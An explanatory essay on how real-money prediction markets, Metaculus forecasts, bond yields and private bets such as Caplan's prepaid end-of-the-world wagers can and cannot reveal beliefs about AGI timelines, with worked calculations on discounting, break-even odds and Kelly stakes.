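Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. Kalshi is an American exchange regulated by the CFTC, whose register, *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), lists a contract on whether OpenAI will claim to have achieved AGI. Polymarket settles many of its contracts through a system called UMA, in which someone proposes a result that stands unless another person puts up money to dispute it. Holders of UMA's token vote on disputes.

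Traders who can lose real money have a reason to read the rules closely, but that can make the price less useful to everyone else. If traders think a contract may pay out on a technicality, the price will include that chance. Astral Codex Ten complains that gaming of resolution criteria is a constant nuisance on these sites.

### What a price means ten years out

A simple contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose this "yes" contract costs 30 cents. A trader who gives the event a 40% chance expects to get 40 cents back, and should buy. A trader who gives it a 20% chance should buy "no" for 70 cents, because they expect to get 80 cents back. Their trades push the price towards an average of their beliefs, weighted by how much money each puts in, so people read 30 cents as a 30% chance.

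This works well enough for an event next month. If the contract resolves in ten years, the traders' money is stuck for ten years, and they could have earned interest on it. At 4% a year, a dollar in ten years is worth

d = 1/1.04¹⁰ ≈ 0.676

today. A trader who gives the event probability p should therefore buy "yes" only if it costs less than d × p, and "no" only if it costs less than d × (1 − p). One "yes" and one "no" together always pay $1, and on most exchanges their prices add up to about $1.

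| Trader's probability | Buys "yes" if it costs less than | Buys "no" if "yes" costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 cents | 39 cents |
| 50% | 34 cents | 66 cents |
| 90% | 61 cents | 93 cents |

The trader does better not to trade when the price is between these two. The gap between them is 1 − d, or about 32 cents, whatever probability the trader gives the event. Suppose everyone agrees that the event has a 10% chance, but "yes" costs 39 cents. That price is almost four times too high, but nobody gains by correcting it, because "no" would cost 61 cents and pay 90 cents on average after ten years, and 61 cents in a savings account would grow to the same amount.

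A fee of 2 cents per contract would widen the gap by another 4 cents, and an exchange that pays interest on stakes would narrow it. Traders can also sell before the ten years are up, once the price has moved in their favor. But then they are betting on what other traders will come to believe, which may have little to do with when AGI arrives.

The value of the winnings is a separate problem. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance within ten years and thinks that a dollar will be worth only a fifth as much to them if it comes, because goods will be abundant or because they may not live to spend it. A "yes" contract is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the trader, and a dollar in the bank, which they keep in either case, is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Dividing the first by the second and allowing for interest, the most the trader should pay for "yes" is

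0.676 × 0.1/0.6 ≈ 11 cents.

By the same reasoning, the trader should buy "no" once "yes" costs more than 44 cents. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance would therefore bet against it at 45 cents. Private bettors can partly avoid this problem by having the doubter pay first, but standard exchange contracts don't provide for this. Long-dated market prices therefore probably understate the likelihood of AGI, at least when traders expect it to change what money is worth.

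### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus asks separately about a "weakly general" AI system and about the "first general" one. The weak question started out as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and its early wording required a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, an award in a contest for chatbots;
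- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader has to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the maths section of the SAT, working from images of the exam pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system has to be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on the SAT problems, so developers can't simply combine four specialised programs. A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it.

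AI had apparently done most of these four tasks by early 2026, though no employer needs an AI that can do them. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a post by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, listing three as achieved: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. But the question requires a single system to do all four, and the Atari game was still outstanding. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had already bet on "no" for these two reasons. Since no company makes money from *Montezuma's Revenge*, the date may depend on when somebody decides to test a strong general system on it.

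The "first general" question is stricter and has four conditions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question, gives the first as a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio and the judges try hard to expose the machine. Longterm Wiki lists the other three. The system must assemble a 1:8-scale model Ferrari or an equivalent, average 90% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS set at the first attempt.

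The model car requirement makes this partly a question about robots. Someone who expects AI to do all remote work by 2028 could reasonably give a date years later if they think robotic hands will lag behind. No condition requires the system to be cheap or good at any particular job. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work but requires professional skill at a limited cost, so its panel's 2050 and the Metaculus date are forecasts of quite different events.

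Copies of the Metaculus pages from different dates show how the medians moved. The ranges in brackets are the middle half of the distribution.

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 – June 2030) | |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
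| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. The passage of time alone should have moved it later, because the forecast put so much probability on the near future. If forecasters had learned only that no system had qualified by June 2026, a smooth curve through the August 2025 figures would have given a new median in early 2029. The actual June median was about eight months earlier, so on balance the forecasters had probably seen progress as good rather than disappointing.

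The change after July is harder to explain away. In three months, the median date moved earlier by almost a year on the weak question and by nearly two years on the stricter one, although the passage of time alone would have moved both later.

Both questions were still open on 26 October, but forecasters gave a 25% chance that the answer to the weak one was a date before 23 September. This may not be a mistake, because under the rules the answer is the date on which developers first described the qualifying system in public, even if the judges reach their verdict much later. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system already qualified, and others may have left old forecasts in place.

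Manifold's copy of the stricter question has shown an "expected" year of 2036, which looks much later than the Metaculus dates. Most of that gap may be because Manifold gives a mean instead of a median. The Manifold market also had only 23 traders, compared with about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus.

### When a company says it has AGI

The best-known real-money contracts on AGI can pay out before it is achieved. Kalshi's contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, according to the rules in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. In April 2026, prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Polymarket had a similar contract, priced at 12% in June according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*.

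The year 2030 is already far enough away for interest to matter. If a trader could earn 4% elsewhere and the exchange paid nothing on stakes, the trader would buy "yes" at 44 cents only if they thought the probability was above 51%, and "no" only if they thought it was below 35%. The price is therefore consistent with traders' estimates lying anywhere between 35% and 51%.

Announcement and arrival can come apart in both directions. OpenAI could build AGI and keep quiet about it to avoid regulation or panic, or it could declare victory with a system that most researchers consider short of the mark. Another company could also get there first. A trader pricing the 2030 contract has to average the chance of an announcement if OpenAI has AGI by then and the chance if it doesn't, weighting each case by its probability. Here are two invented traders who would both consider 44% the right figure:

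| | OpenAI has AGI | Announces if it has | Announces if it hasn't | Chance of an announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cynic | 20% | 80% | 35% | 44% |
| Believer | 60% | 70% | 5% | 44% |

Two traders can accept the same price in a market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI, even if one thinks AGI at OpenAI is three times as likely as the other does, because they may also disagree about how readily the company would announce it. A sudden rise in the price might mean that a new model is impressive, or only that a chief executive has started using the word "AGI" more freely. Employees may also know about a planned announcement before anyone else, which makes betting against one risky for outsiders.

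One big advantage of the contracts is that they are fairly easy to settle. Metaculus ran a question on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI. It resolved "no" without anyone having to decide how intelligent GPT-5 was. The Manifold market on drop-in remote workers is much closer to what people want to know, but its creator and traders may disagree about how it should resolve.

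### Interest rates as a forecast

In January 2023, three economists pointed out that a far larger market might already hold a forecast of AGI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that people who expected transformative AI soon would save less, whether they expected it to go well or badly. If it will make them rich, they have less reason to put money aside now. If it will kill them, they won't be around to spend their savings. In both cases lenders would demand a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what is known.)

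The standard formula behind the argument is

r = ρ + γ × g.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. ρ measures impatience, including the chance of dying before enjoying the money. γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, a person who consumes 1% more values an additional dollar about 1% less, and if γ is 2, about 2% less.

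With ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the real interest rate, r, is 3%. On a Metaculus question about world economic growth five years after AGI, the median of 35 forecasters was 7.4% a year. If consumption grew at that rate, r would be 8.4%. If growth stayed at 2% but people saw a 2% chance of extinction every year, ρ would rise to about 3% and r to about 5%.

A long-term bond mixes these possibilities. Suppose investors give a 50% chance that AGI arrives in exactly ten years and then raises growth to 7.4% for the next twenty. We can work out what they should pay today for a bond that returns one inflation-adjusted dollar after thirty years:

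1. Without AGI, the rate is 3% for thirty years, and the bond is worth e^(−0.9), or about 41 cents.
2. With AGI, the rate is 3% for ten years and 8.4% for twenty. The bond is worth e^(−1.98), or about 14 cents.
3. The average of the two is 27 cents, which corresponds to a yield of about 4.3% a year.

A 50% chance of AGI within a decade would therefore raise the thirty-year real yield from 3% to 4.3%. This is less than 4.8%, the midpoint between the yields with and without AGI, because a dollar matters more to people in a future without AGI, and that future therefore has more influence on the bond's price. The same effect lowers the price of an AGI contract.

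Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood. Someone who believed investors were underestimating it could bet against them. In the example, they would sell the bond short at 41 cents and buy it back at 27 once other investors accepted even odds. They could collect the profit before AGI arrived, while money still had its usual value.

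This bet might not correct the price. The investor has to keep the position open until others change their minds, which could take many years, and could lose heavily if yields fell in the meantime. Few professional traders can hold a position that looks wrong for that long. If the people with short timelines have little money compared with pension funds and central banks, the yield will mostly reflect the beliefs and needs of those institutions. Chow and colleagues allowed for this by presenting market inefficiency as one of their two possibilities, but it makes low yields weaker evidence for long timelines than they would be in an efficient market.

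Some evidence supports the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues compared countries using medium-term real rates instead of short-term ones, and found that rates were higher where people expected faster growth and where growth turned out to be faster. Several earlier studies had found little connection, or even a negative one. No country has ever grown as fast as the more dramatic AI forecasts imply, so applying the formula to those forecasts means extrapolating well beyond the data.

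Other economists doubt that "growth" in the formula is the right thing to measure. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) relays the objection that growth can mean either more of the goods people already have or new and better ones. If AI is going to offer treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar may buy more happiness in 2045 than it does now, so people would want to save money for later.

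Uncertainty can also lower interest rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may save more as a precaution. In the simplest version of the theory, if a year's growth has a standard deviation of σ, the interest rate falls by about γ²σ²/2. With γ = 2, this is less than a tenth of a percentage point when σ is 2%, but two percentage points when σ is 10%.

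### Yields around model releases

Even if the theory is right, the level of interest rates can't show what investors think about AI, because too many other things affect it. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among American central bankers over the natural rate, roughly the real rate that keeps the economy steady. One of them, Stephen Miran, argued that recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was strongly pushing that rate down. Such an effect could hide a large rise caused by AI.

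Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to avoid this problem by examining how yields changed when news about AI arrived. The current version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They measured yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds (the latter known as TIPS) from several weeks before each release to several weeks after.

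Bond yields fell around AI model releases, though they should have risen if investors had been raising their expectations of growth or extinction. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields were still lower six weeks later. Most of the fall began about 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Information may have leaked, since outside testers often get models early, but something unrelated to the release could also have lowered yields.

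Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus to classify the releases. They counted a release as a sign of faster progress if the median for the "first general" question moved earlier in the weeks around it, and of slower progress if the median moved later. The falls in yields were concentrated around the 17 "faster" releases.

To test whether chance could explain the results, the researchers drew random dates from the same calendar years 5,000 times and counted how often these dates produced changes as large. In a second test, they kept the release dates and shifted the whole yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The table shows the p-values, adjusted for the number of bonds examined. A low value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

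| | Random dates, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" releases | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" releases | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The "faster" result is fairly robust. It held when any one release was removed, though not for every possible removal of two or three. It also held with controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and news sentiment. An earlier version of the study, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields, and the "faster" releases of 2025 showed the same pattern.

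There is still reason for caution. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so the windows around them overlap heavily and leave few ordinary days for comparison. The effect is also suspiciously large. In a simple model with γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If the effects of all 30 releases added up, they would total about 1.5 points, which is most of the usual US growth per person. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes large and the model's assumptions restrictive.

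Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that bond yields fell around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. It isn't obvious why whether a model is open or closed should matter if investors were reacting only to the speed of AI progress.

### Why yields might fall

The new models may have made investors less worried about extinction, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the same simple model, the average release would have to lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi define an extreme outcome as either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. They could partly test this explanation because both outcomes would make ordinary bonds and TIPS equally worthless. A change in their probability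 should therefore move both prices in proportion and leave the ratio between them unchanged, but the ratio did change for bonds of about nine years and longer.

The formula above treats everyone as one average person who gets richer as the economy grows, but AI might instead enrich people who own shares and take work away from those who don't. People who expect to lose out would want to save, and the owners might also save much of their gains, so demand for safe bonds could rise along with growth. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model of this kind. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

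A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had published a model with the opposite result. In it, people race to accumulate wealth before AGI arrives because having more wealth at that point brings a strategic advantage, and this pushes interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Both models come from the same economist and seem reasonable, which suggests that theory doesn't yet settle whether yields should rise or fall.

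Andrews and Farboodi mention a third explanation, that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. They don't think their data can distinguish between the explanations. They conclude only that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, because releases of AI models move the prices of assets that have no direct connection to AI.

That conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't help much with dates. When Chow and colleagues wrote their essay, low yields were supposed to show that investors didn't expect AGI for decades. If falling yields can now mean that investors expect it sooner, low yields are compatible with both short and long timelines. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still trying to explain why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth weren't showing up in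 interest rates.

Company spending may be easier to interpret. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025, and from forecasts that they would spend about twice as much in 2026. Unless profits grow to match, the firms risk bankruptcy. In the Wachters' model, investment on this scale makes sense if a boom would multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7 and each of two consecutive years has a 50% chance of bringing one, which gives a 75% chance of at least one boom. But the executives who approve the spending are a small group with unusual beliefs about AI and a strong fear of falling behind their competitors. A boom in one sector could also fall far short of AGI.

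## How a bet on AI timelines works

Two people who disagree about AI can also bet directly with each other. They choose the question, odds and stakes themselves, so other traders don't affect the terms. But an accepted bet shows less about their beliefs than people often assume. Payment is also awkward, because someone who expects AI to upend the economy or kill everyone may never be able to use the winnings.

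### What accepting a bet shows

If someone risks $3 to win $1 and has a probability p of winning, their expected gain is p × $1 − (1 − p) × $3. This is positive only when p is above 75%. In general, someone who risks a to win b has a break-even probability of

p = a / (a + b).

A person who takes the $3 bet for the money must therefore think they have more than a 75% chance of winning. Their acceptance doesn't show how much more, because someone who was 76% sure and someone who was 99% sure would both take the bet.

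In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu responded to a post that gave more than a 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. They listed seven milestones, including a robot that can unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and offered to bet that no more than one would be reached by 2030. Anyone who accepted would risk $3 for every $1 they could win, so they needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two would be reached by then.

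One reader objected that someone could believe the 30% claim and still turn down the bet. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so the post's author should have put their probability well above 30%. That is reasonable, but how far above depends on how a person expects AGI to arrive. Someone who expects software to improve itself very suddenly may not expect the dishwasher robot to come before AGI.

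The odds can also favour the person who expects upheaval. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gives the terms of one such bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times or at most half its 2024 level. Otherwise he pays Caplan $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the chance of such a change is 1/6, or about 17%, so he could take the bet even if he thinks the change is unlikely. Caplan needs to be more than 83% sure that it won't happen.

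Some arrangements allow only even odds. In the Long Now Foundation's Long Bets service, both sides put up the same amount, and the winner's chosen charity receives both stakes plus half the investment income. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* points out that someone who thinks an event is 60% likely can't bet at even odds against someone who is certain of it, although their estimates are 40 percentage points apart.

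After the service's fee, the winner's charity gets 1 + G dollars for each dollar the winner staked, where G is what a dollar would have grown to if invested elsewhere. A bettor therefore needs a probability of winning of more than G/(1 + G) to expect to do better than by investing the money for charity. At a 7% return, this threshold is 60% for a six-year bet, 75% for 16 years and 90% for 32, according to *Long Bets by Confidence Level*. For a ten-year bet it is about 66%, so two people would both expect to gain only if one gave the event more than a 66% chance and the other gave it less than 34%.

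### The prepaid bet

Karnofsky's break-even probability of 17% doesn't account for the possibility that money may be worth less to the winner after an upheaval, which also distorts long-dated market prices. If his winnings were worth a fifth as much to him, his break-even probability would be 50%, and if he expected to be dead, no odds would be good enough. Fox writes in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that both the bettors and the currency may be missing or altered beyond recognition.

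In a prepaid bet, the person who doubts a catastrophe will happen pays first. The economist Garett Jones, in Econlib (2012), called it an "uninsurance policy", because the believer collects a premium now and pays out only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. He suggested that a believer who received $1 today might owe $2 in twelve years if they could put up collateral, or perhaps $4 if they couldn't.

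Caplan has made two such bets. In 2017 he paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan announced a bet with Greg Colburn on the same terms. Caplan paid Colburn $250, and Colburn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives.

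Colburn's bet had about 3.7 years to run. Suppose money can earn a 5% real return elsewhere. Then $250 would grow to

250 × 1.05³·⁷ ≈ $300

by 2030. If Colburn gives the end of the world a probability q, he expects to repay (1 − q) × $500. He breaks even when this equals $300, so q is 40%. Yudkowsky was also promising to pay back double, but he had almost 13 years to do it, which makes his break-even probability much more sensitive to interest.

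| Real return available elsewhere | Yudkowsky's break-even chance of doom | Colburn's |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |

Assuming a 5% return on the money, the bet was worth taking if Yudkowsky thought the world had at least about a 6% chance of ending by 2030. So the bet doesn't show that he expected it to end by then, though some people cite it as proof.

Caplan's estimate of the chance of extinction may hardly affect whether he should take the bet. If he invested the $250 instead, he would have $300 if the world survived, compared with $500 from the bet, and neither sum would be any use to him if the world ended. He should therefore prefer the bet to investing whatever his estimate, as long as he trusts Colburn to pay. Caplan made much the same point about the 2017 bet, which he described as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below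 5.5%. His estimate would matter more if he would otherwise have spent the $250 straight away.

Both bets are about extinction, so they test AI timelines only indirectly. The chance of AI killing everyone by 2030 is roughly the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone before the deadline. Someone who puts these at 70% and 30% should estimate a 21% chance of extinction and refuse Colburn's terms, while someone who puts them at 45% and 95% should estimate 43% and accept, despite having the longer timeline. Caplan will win both bets if people are still alive in 2030, even if machines are doing all the work.

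### Borrowing instead

Colburn's side of the bet amounts to a loan at about 21% a year above inflation, which he never has to repay if the world ends. He wouldn't have to repay an ordinary bank loan in that case either, so a pessimist who can borrow at a lower rate elsewhere is better off doing that, however likely they think the end of the world is.

This objection came up over a larger bet in 2024. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes paying €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. (He is probably Caplan's Colburn, despite the spelling.) If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation. The commenter Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn could have borrowed the money, given it to PauseAI and repaid only about €15,000 after four years.

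Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was small and irregular. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at around 10%, but the rate might rise and he might lose the collateral. He also wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. He put the chance of not having to repay Grilo at about 50%, slightly above the break-even figure at a 5% return.

Some people have suggested making the loan openly, with the doubter lending at a high rate and collecting nothing until the deadline. The highest rate a pessimist should accept depends on the danger they see. If money earns 5% elsewhere and they think there is a 10% chance of doom each year, they should be willing to pay up to

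1.05/0.90 − 1 ≈ 17%

a year. But a market in such loans wouldn't reveal this rate if banks were lending at 8%. Robin Hanson, another George Mason economist, had raised the problem when Yudkowsky proposed a similar contract years before his bet with Caplan. Yudkowsky gave up the idea, according to a discussion under Fox's post.

### A series of short contracts

Besiroglu proposed another way to pay people while money is still useful. In *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), he suggests that two people bet on a distant event but settle after, say, five years, on the basis of what they then believe:

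1. They agree on odds for the distant event.
2. After five years, each privately reports their current odds to an intermediary, who announces both at once.
3. Either person can end the bet. If they do, the loser pays according to how far the average of the two reports has moved from the original odds.
4. Each must accept a further bet at the odds they have just reported, on whichever side the other person chooses.

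Suppose a believer and a doubter agree on a 40% chance of AGI by 2040, with $1,000 at stake in total. Five years later, the believer says 70% and the doubter still says 40%. The average of their estimates has risen 15 points to 55%, so the doubter owes the believer 15% of the stake, or $150.

The doubter could avoid paying by pretending to believe 10%, which would bring the average back to 40%. But then the believer could pay $100 for a new contract that pays out $1,000 if AGI arrives. The doubter really thinks that contract is worth $400, so would expect to lose $300 on it to save $150. If the new contract paid out only $100, the expected loss would be $30 and the doubter would gain by lying. In this simple version, the follow-up bet must be more than half the size of the original to keep both people honest. Besiroglu asks only for "a non-trivial fraction", which may be too little.

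Even honest reports can lead to odd payments. For example, the believer might put the probability at 70% and the doubter at 30%, but the believer bargains well and gets odds of 40%. Five years later, nothing has happened to change either person's mind. The average of their reports is 50%, so the doubter still pays $100. Besiroglu replied to a similar objection that someone who gets favourable odds has an advantage in any bet. He is right, but onlookers therefore can't treat the payment as evidence about AI.

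Another reader asked why anyone would expect an opponent they consider irrational to get closer to the truth in five years, and recommended finding and betting on cruxes instead. That is usually the better plan if the two people can find a suitable question. Besiroglu intended his procedure for cases where they can't.

### Other ways to pay

Bettors can also tie the stakes to wealth. Hanson and Joshua Fox bet on whether the first AGI to dominate will be based on emulations of human brains. The loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in a fund of large American companies at the time of the bet is worth when the bet is settled. Two people could instead each stake 1% of their net worth. If AI makes everyone ten times richer, a fixed $1,000 will hardly matter, but 1% of net worth still might. Neither arrangement helps if the winner is dead or money has no use.

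Payment in kind may suit people who want influence more than cash. Someone with short timelines could pay a sceptic now for two hours of recorded argument, hoping to change the sceptic's mind or the audience's. They could also ask for a share of the sceptic's working hours over the next five years and, in return, promise the same share of their own hours for the rest of their life. This would give them help when they think it matters most, but few sceptics would commit that much of their career on such terms.

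People who bet on AI timelines often have more at stake in reputation than in money. *Betting on AI risk* compares a public prediction to a cheap financial option, because the forecaster risks a little reputation to gain more if the prediction comes true. This works well for a bet on what AI will be able to do in 2030, but not for a bet on extinction. Yudkowsky will lose credibility if his prediction of extinction is wrong, but he can't gain any if it is right, because everyone will be dead. A pessimist might still accept such a bet to draw attention to the danger now.

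Fox also suggests betting on what informed people will believe later, when the event is closer. Such a bet can pay out long before any catastrophe, but the bettors are then forecasting opinion, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about its own panel.

### Lessons from poker

Poker players make decisions like these many times in an evening. No established exercise seems to use a poker format for AI timelines, but some habits of good players still apply.

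Poker players compare the price of each decision with their chance of winning. If the pot holds $90 and staying in costs $30, a player risks $30 to win $90, so by the break-even formula they need at least a 25% chance of winning. A player with a 30% chance should pay, even though they will lose most of the time.

They also keep their stakes small compared with their bankroll, the money they have set aside for betting. The Kelly formula gives the fraction of the bankroll that makes it grow fastest in the long run:

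f = p − (1 − p)/b,

where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit per dollar staked. Take someone who gets Karnofsky's odds of 5 to 1 and gives the upheaval a 30% chance. Ignoring any change in the value of money, the formula says to stake

0.30 − 0.70/5 = 16%

of the bankroll. If the true chance is 20%, the right stake is only 4%. The bet is still a good one at 20%, but someone who repeatedly staked 16% on such bets would slowly lose money, because the occasional wins wouldn't make up for the losses. Many gamblers therefore stake half of what the formula recommends, or less. Anyone betting on AI has even more reason for caution, since an error of ten percentage points would be unremarkable.

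The formula also works in reverse, to estimate a bettor's belief from the size of the stake. Someone who bets $1,000 at 5 to 1 out of a bankroll of $200,000 is staking 0.5%, which corresponds to a probability of about 17.1%, barely above the break-even probability of 16.7%. People make small bets for many other reasons, so this shows only that a small stake is poor evidence of a strong belief.

Finally, good players judge a decision separately from its result. A player who pays $30 with a 30% chance of winning has played well whether or not they win the hand. Someone who took Karnofsky's side with good reasons for a 30% estimate would likewise have made a good decision, even if no upheaval had happened by the end of 2044.

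Poker players play thousands of hands, while a timeline bet is a single event. A player who wins 55% of their even-money bets needs about 400 of them before their expected profit reaches two standard errors. Making many bets on AI at once wouldn't help much, because a general speed-up or slowdown would affect most of them together. Poker players can also turn over the cards afterwards and work out what their chances were, but if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, nobody will be able to calculate whether a 40% forecast was right.

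### Objections to betting

The stakes are usually small compared with what the bettors believe is at risk. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that everyone will soon be dead won't much mind losing $500. One reader of Econlib (2016) argued that Caplan's small stakes didn't matter, because the real penalty for losing a public bet is humiliation. Another pointed out that Caplan has promised, in his "Bettor's Oath", not to shame people who lose to him. The oath presumably makes people more willing to bet with him, but it also removes some of the penalty that was supposed to make the bet meaningful.

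Public bets also attract attention, and some people may bet mainly to get it. Colbourn acknowledged that signalling was a major motive for his bet with Grilo. A commenter objected that bets become weaker evidence of what anyone believes when people accept bad odds for publicity. I wouldn't dismiss such bets, and neither would most people in that discussion, but the objection has merit because someone can care enough about a cause to pay for publicity without putting their probability above the break-even point. A long record of profits from anonymous trades would be better evidence.

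Default is a more practical danger. In a discussion titled *Betting on bad futures*, one reader noted that someone who expects the world to end will spend all their money beforehand, so a sensible doubter would never lend to them. Another answered that the believer could still work to pay off the debt. Collateral protects the doubter but can defeat the purpose of borrowing. If Colbourn had needed to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he could have given PauseAI €10,000 of his own money instead. A house is better collateral because the owner can keep living in it.

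Assuming a 5% real return, Grilo calculated that he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised money on average, and he expected to receive 90%. He put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year, so the risk of Colbourn defaulting mattered far more to him.

The law may not help the winner collect. Colbourn had heard that a contract using his house as security probably wouldn't be enforceable, and was prepared to rely on his public reputation instead. *Long Term Bets* (2019) describes confirming bets by email when the other person can be trusted with the sum involved. Relying on trust works between friends, but it limits the size of the bets and the choice of opponents. *Practical ways to actualize our beliefs into concrete bets* warns that a company holding the stakes for decades might itself disappear or refuse to pay.

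Some of Fox's readers worried that large bets on disasters would give people a reason to cause them. Others replied that financial markets already create this incentive, since traders can profit from wars and epidemics. With stakes of a few hundred dollars, the danger is negligible.

People could also find better uses for the money. A reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer complained that someone who locked up $3,000 until 2030 to win $1,000 would earn only 33% in nearly eight years. That is less than 4% a year even if they were certain to win, and an index fund would probably return more. In a prepaid bet, having other uses for the money can instead be a reason to take part. Colbourn thought €10,000 would do much more good at PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much at the end of 2027, while Grilo wanted more money for animal welfare later, so each could reasonably expect the bet to help his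 own cause.

### Should pessimists be in debt?

When Caplan announced the bet with Colburn, he said he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. If they took their view seriously, he wrote, they "obviously would so borrow".

How much they should borrow depends on how likely they think doom is. Suppose someone expects the same income in each of two four-year periods, can borrow or save at 20% interest per period, and thinks they have a probability s of surviving into the second. Suppose also that an extra dollar matters half as much to them when they are spending twice as much. To get the most out of both periods, they should borrow a fraction

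x = (1 − 1.2s) / (1.2 × (1 + s))

of one period's income.

| Chance of doom within four years | What the person should do |
|---|---|
| 0% | save 8% of the period's income |
| 20% | borrow 2% |
| 50% | borrow 22% |
| 90% | borrow 67% |

Someone who sees a 20% chance of doom within four years should mostly stop saving, which Caplan would never notice in conversation. People with decades to repay could borrow more at the higher probabilities, but at 20% the figure would still be only about 4%. At 10% annual interest, the rate Colbourn paid on his crypto loan, they shouldn't borrow at all unless they put the chance of doom above about 32%.

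Caplan's argument therefore has some force against people who see at least a 50% chance of doom within a few years, but very little against the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, whose median forecast of 25% by 2100 averages less than half a percentage point a year.

Even the most pessimistic people have reasons not to borrow heavily. Most loans require payments long before the predicted catastrophe, and banks limit how much they will lend. Many people who worry about AI would rather spend money on preventing a catastrophe than on themselves, and they need to stay solvent to keep working on it. Colbourn refused to run up debts he wouldn't repay, which he compared to the short-term thinking that had created the danger. The borrowing argument also undermines the bet Caplan attached it to. If pessimists can borrow cheaply, they have no financial reason to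 accept his 21%, so their refusal isn't evidence about whether they expect a catastrophe.

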